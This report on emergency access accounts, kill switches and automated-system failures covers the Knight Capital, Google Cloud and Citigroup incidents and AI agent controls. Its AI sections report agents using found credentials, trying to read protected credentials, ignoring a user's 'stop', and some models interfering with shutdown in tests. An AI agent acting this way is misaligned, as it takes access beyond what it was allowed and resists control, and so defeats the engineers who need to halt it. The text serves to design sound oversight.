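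### Drills smaller than the real failure

Rogers, Facebook and Optus had all practiced for smaller failures than the outages they suffered. Rogers held drills before its 2022 outage without discovering that its operations center lacked a backup connection or that staff would be unable to call each other. Facebook had rehearsed losing a region but not its whole backbone, and Optus had rehearsed losing entire states but not the whole country.

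Some drills also leave the equipment untouched. After its outage, Rogers held several tabletop drills, in which staff talked through imaginary incidents and acted out their roles. Xona Partners recommended going further, with drills for broad failures of routing or DNS. In a discussion, someone can say "we would connect through the management network" without anyone realizing that it would be down. Engineers would find this out within minutes if they disconnected a test site.

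A realistic drill can cause an outage, so companies have reason to start with one site or a copy of the system. They can also test parts of the procedure with little effort and without touching customers' traffic. For example, someone can open the safe, log in, make a harmless change and check that the alert arrives. Joyner and colleagues suggest setting a minimum interval between exercises for each engineer, with exceptions for people who regularly do equivalent work.

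### A standing target for intruders

The strongest argument against emergency accounts is that the features that make them reliable also make them useful to attackers. The accounts have great power, are always active, and are exempt from many login rules. Joyner and colleagues warn against special accounts that bypass the system for canceling credentials, since an attacker who captures one might be impossible to shut out. Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities and colleges, recommends no more than three emergency accounts, because each extra one may give attackers another way in. It also advises against names such as "Breakglass" or "Admin". A bland name could delay an intruder slightly, but anyone who can list the administrators will still find the account.

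Splitting a credential so that nobody can use it alone makes it harder to steal, but also harder for operators to use. Suppose the parts are kept in separate safes, operators have a 90% chance of opening any one safe in an emergency, a thief has a 1% chance, and the safes are independent of each other.

| Arrangement | Operators can log in | A thief can log in |
|---|---|---|
| A complete credential in each of two safes | 99% | 2% |
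| Half a password in each of two safes | 81% | 0.01% |
| Parts of a password in three safes, any two of which are enough | 97% | 0.03% |

The third arrangement is a good compromise on these numbers. The company can divide the password into three parts and put a different pair in each safe, so that any two safes contain all three. But the calculation assumes that the safes fail independently, which wasn't true of Google's Australian safe. If the combinations to all three safes are in one password manager, an outage of that password manager can make all three impossible to open.

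Login alarms work unusually well on emergency accounts because nobody uses these accounts on a normal day. Every login is a drill, an emergency or an intrusion, and a phone call can usually establish which. On an ordinary account, a thief can look like an employee working odd hours, so an alarm will often be wrong. But an alarm comes only after the login, and an intruder with administrator powers could do a lot of damage in a few minutes and could try to turn off the alerts. Sending alerts to a system that the emergency account doesn't control is therefore safer. It also helps in a real emergency, when the usual monitoring may be down.

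Nobody can calculate whether the protection emergency accounts offer is worth the risk without figures on how often intruders misuse them. For a company that could lose its only way into its systems, two well-guarded accounts seem clearly better than none. There is less reason to add more accounts, and even less to rely on a password that many people know.

### Should an AI agent have the emergency keys?

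Administrators disagree about whether even ordinary programs should have emergency access. Merill's *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* describes a poll on whether an app's account, which no person logs in to, should serve as a backup emergency administrator. The 817 votes showed no clear consensus.

If an AI operations agent can see that someone has logged in with an emergency account, it can stop making changes and is less likely to mistake that person for an intruder. It could also check every night whether a new login rule would block the emergency accounts, which would catch a problem much sooner than a test every 90 days. Both tasks require only read access to settings and logs.

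An agent should not be able to read the emergency credentials. The PocketOS agent searched files for a token and used the one it found, and in tests by Chen and colleagues, a blocked agent tried to read protected credentials. Unlike a password in a file, a physical key in a safe is out of an agent's reach.

An engineer who has got in through the emergency account can give an agent a narrow, temporary permission for a specific repair, rather than letting the agent use emergency access itself. Emergency access removes the checks that limit an agent's mistakes, at a time when the system is in an unusual state and the agent's diagnosis is least reliable. There is still a reasonable case for allowing it, since a long outage can do serious harm and the agent could start repairs at 3 AM while the engineers were still waking up. Waiting for an engineer delays the repair, but the agent can use that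 time to collect evidence and prepare commands.

The power to change emergency accounts is the most dangerous of the three. An agent told to remove unused accounts might delete them, and a security agent might suspend one because its sudden login looks suspicious. Either mistake could turn a difficult outage into a complete lockout. The login system itself should therefore block the agent from changing these accounts, and the agent must not be able to change that rule or give itself a more powerful role. A company can test this in its next drill by having the agent try to disable a spare emergency account.

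## Do kill switches stop automated systems in time?

Once engineers can reach a system, they may most urgently need to stop a program that is still doing damage. A kill switch is a way, prepared in advance, to quickly stop an automated system or one of its functions. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had no kill switch for the program that sent its orders to the stock market, and it lost more than $460 million on unwanted trades made over about 45 minutes. Google had a switch when its cloud services failed worldwide on June 12, 2025, but needed up to 40 minutes to apply it everywhere.

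### Five ways to stop an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent at the online shop is moving 40,000 customer orders to a new database. Every 30 seconds it copies 1,000 orders and deletes the originals. An engineer notices that the copies have no delivery addresses. For every minute the engineer takes to stop the agent, it deletes another 2,000 addresses.

The engineer could try to stop the agent in five ways. The times below are rough because they depend on how the company built its systems.

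| Method | What must still work | Time to stop | What may be left half-done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | The agent's software and the model's judgment | Seconds, or never | Depends on what the agent does next |
| Set a pause flag | The flag's storage and the software that reads it | Until the next check | Orders split between two databases, but no broken batch |
| End its process | Access to the machine it runs on | Usually seconds | A partly copied batch, or one that exists twice |
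| Revoke its credentials | The login system, and services that check with it | Seconds to hours | The same, with the agent still running |
| Cut the network or power | A separate control for either one | Seconds | Interrupted work in every program on the same equipment |

A pause flag is a stored yes-or-no value that the agent's software checks before each step. It leaves the least work half-done, because the software can finish a batch before it stops. But if one step is a ten-minute copying command, the agent may take ten minutes to pause. Engineers also have to decide what the software should do when it can't read the flag. Stopping is usually safer, but then a fault in the flag's storage could halt every agent in the company.

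Ending the process works even if the software ignores the flag. But a control loop may restart it, just as the shop's program kept restarting the servers an operator had shut down. The database may also continue a deletion it has already received.

Revoking credentials can stop an agent that runs on a supplier's machines, where the engineer can't end the process. However, some services check only a token's expiry time and don't query the login system to see whether someone has canceled it. A canceled eight-hour token could therefore keep working until it expires. The agent may also find another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

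Cutting the network or power doesn't depend on the agent's software, but it may also disable the engineer's tools. After a network cut, the agent's process keeps running and may resume work when the connection returns.

In this example, the engineer would probably set the flag and then revoke the agent's database credentials if the deletions hadn't stopped within a minute. A manual switch helps only when the damage takes longer than the operator needs to react, so none of these methods would have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

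### Why a typed "stop" is not a switch

A separate program runs a language model's commands. The program sends the model the task and the results so far as text, and the model replies with the next command. The program runs that command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

A typed "stop" is added to the text the model reads. If a command is running, the model may not receive the message until the command finishes. The model then produces its next reply from the whole text, including the original instructions to complete the task. A good model will usually stop, but nothing in the program guarantees it. The OpenClaw agent kept clearing an inbox after its user had told it to stop.

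A kill switch acts on the program around the model. If that program ends the cycle or refuses to run more commands, the model's next reply has no effect. Typing "stop" can also work as a switch if the program intercepts the word and ends the cycle before the model receives it. Users can't tell from a chat window whether the program or the model handled the word, so a company should test this by typing "stop" during a long, harmless task. Some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, so the agent also shouldn't have permission to change the switch.

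When there is time, asking an agent to stop is still worthwhile because it can list what it left unfinished. An engineer who ends its process instead has to work that out from the logs.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

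The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until it had filled a customer's whole order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and didn't retest Power Peg. The function could still run, but it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

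When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts. They couldn't quickly find its source, because the account collected trades from several places. The main monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and its reports became inaccurate during heavy trading.

Technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

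Reverting to the older version, the usual remedy, failed at Knight because that version was the defective one. If staff had disconnected the router before trying repairs, a wrong guess would have delayed the fix but caused no further trades. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to customers, which may have made staff reluctant to do it without a written rule.

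Knight lost an average of more than $10 million for each minute of trading. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after ten minutes would have saved roughly $360 million. But a stop could not have reversed the trades already made. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold, and getting out of them cost $460 million.

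An automatic limit could have acted much sooner than a person. The account where the trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed it in about a second. A limit that low might also have halted legitimate trading on other days. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

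Knight also missed a chance to prevent the losses. Starting at 8:01 AM, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

In every region, a program called Service Control checks each request that a customer's program makes to Google's cloud services, including whether the customer has permission and is within its quota, or usage limit. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on the outage. According to the report, engineers added a new quota check on May 29. They released it region by region, but this didn't expose a bug in the code, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change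 arrived. As a precaution, they included a "red button" that could turn the new check off.

At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered Google's databases and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

| Time after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the outage |
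| Within 10 minutes | They identify the cause |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and regions are beginning to recover |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The us-central1 region fully recovers |

The button worked, and it was probably much faster than writing and releasing a correction. It turned off only one check and left the others running. But after finding the cause, engineers needed about 15 minutes to get the button ready and up to another 15 to apply it everywhere. The bad data had spread in seconds. To measure how fast its kill switch is, a company has to time the whole process, from the first alert until the last machine has stopped.

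Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all relied on. Google had not programmed them to wait random, increasingly long periods between attempts, which would have spread out the load. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they had to decide whether to switch to a backup without knowing what had gone wrong.

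Google said it would redesign Service Control so that requests can still go through when one of these checks fails. This is reasonable for quota checks, since the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for a while, but it would be dangerous for a check that keeps intruders out.

### Who takes over after a stop?

Stopping a program is safe only if its work can wait or something else can do it. In October 2025, AWS was able to turn off automatic failover because healthy machines could carry the traffic. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

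Suppose an AI program at a water plant controls the pump that adds chlorine, which should be dosed at 2 milligrams per liter. If turning off the program also stops the pump, water leaves the plant without chlorine. If the pump keeps running at its last speed, the dose falls to 1 milligram per liter when morning demand doubles the flow. A conventional controller that adjusts the pump in proportion to the flow would keep the dose at 2 milligrams. An operator could also adjust the pump by hand, if anyone on the shift still knew how.

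In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, gave similar advice in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, with contributions from partners in five other countries. Operational technology means systems that control physical equipment in places such as dams and water plants. The agencies recommend that operators be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that operators set performance and safety limits at which this happens, and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency plans. Like Bainbridge, the agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

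A backup can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. At 6:53 AM on October 20, 2026, a Google data center in the UK lost its main power supply. According to Google Cloud (2026), batteries could carry the load for about five minutes while a controller was supposed to start the diesel generators. Engineers had disconnected the site's other main supply line for repairs, but the line was still live on the utility's side. The controller's sensors detected voltage on that line, so it treated the supply as healthy and didn't start the generators. The standby controller ran the same logic. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out at 7:00.

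Staff switched to a standby supply, and power was back in the data halls by 8:20. The sudden loss had interrupted storage devices while they were working. Engineers held back other services while the devices recovered, to avoid making the problem worse or losing data. More than 99% of the rented servers were working again by 1:08 PM, nearly five hours after the power returned. Cutting power to stop software would probably cause a similar delay in restarting it, at least on a large system. Google has since had staff at the site practice the revised emergency procedure twice per shift.

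### What the law requires

#### Trading

Financial regulators were early to make kill switches compulsory. Article 12 of the EU's rules for trading firms requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order, which would have helped Knight's staff. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of having one button for all its systems, provided that a single decision leads to an immediate withdrawal of orders.

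The duty covers only unfilled orders. A firm in Knight's position could have canceled those, but it would still have owned the shares it had bought. It would also have needed to stop the router from sending new orders.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill function, so that they can cancel a member's orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so. A locked-out firm can therefore get its orders cancelled without relying on its own failed systems. The AI guidance and laws described here contain no comparable duty.

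In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a non-binding briefing for the national authorities that supervise trading. The full text, in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), advises that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. It also advises firms to check the running total of the small orders an algorithm sends against the size of the original order, which would have caught Power Peg.

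The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, focuses on automatic prevention rather than a switch that a person operates. As the SEC describes it, the rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. A broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

#### AI systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. This goes further than the trading rule, which doesn't cover what happens after the stop. This duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027, for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated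 products.

Many operations agents may never fall under Article 14. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but probably not an agent that restarts an online shop's servers. AI used for trading is not currently on the list either, according to RegAlert's copy of the briefing, though the EU reviews the list every year.

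The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary, so an operator that ignores it breaks no rule.

A 2025 Montana law does not require a way to shut down AI in critical infrastructure, although some summaries say it does. The original text, shown with its amendments in the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI. Legislators deleted both duties before passing the bill, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms.

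As enacted, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after putting the system into use. Readers may understandably think the law requires shutdowns, because Montana Free Press' bill tracker *Senate Bill 212* (2025) still has "requiring shutdowns" in its title, although it records that the governor signed the bill on April 16.

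### Do these duties work?

Knight's losses came more than a year after brokers first had to comply with the market access rule. The company had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, but it never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When its chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, he certified only that "processes" existed. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

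A decade later, on May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of two British regulators that fined the bank, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that a trader could override.

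Automatic controls stopped $255 billion of the order before trading began and suspended another $163 billion after it started. The trading program was also designed to spread the sales over the day. Between 8:56 and 9:10, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, and European share prices briefly fell. The trader then noticed the mistake and canceled the rest. The bank lost $48 million.

The bank's monitoring teams did not help stop the order. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it should have shown, and the team emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader canceled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of an order, though the New York desk did. The regulator had repeatedly criticized the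 bank's trading controls in the four years before the incident. The two fines totaled about £62 million.

This case is better evidence for automatic limits than for kill switches. The limits stopped most of the order without anyone having to notice the mistake. The trader could easily cancel the remaining orders after noticing it, but noticing took 14 minutes. The regulators' findings don't show whether the controls that worked existed because of the rules or because a bank has its own reasons not to lose money.

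Enforcement cases, like outage reports, mostly record failures. In 2024, EU regulators carried out a wider review of trading firms' pre-trade controls, the automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. According to RegAlert's copy of the briefing, most firms had such controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". This suggests the duties have led most firms to adopt controls, but of uneven quality. The review doesn't show how many bad orders the controls stopped, or how quickly firms could cancel orders in an emergency.

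Regulators could have a firm run a faulty trading algorithm in a test market, without telling the staff on duty when it will start, and time how long the staff take to notice it and cancel the last order. The same test would work for an AI operations agent on a copy of a live system, and it could also show whether anyone was able to take over the agent's work.
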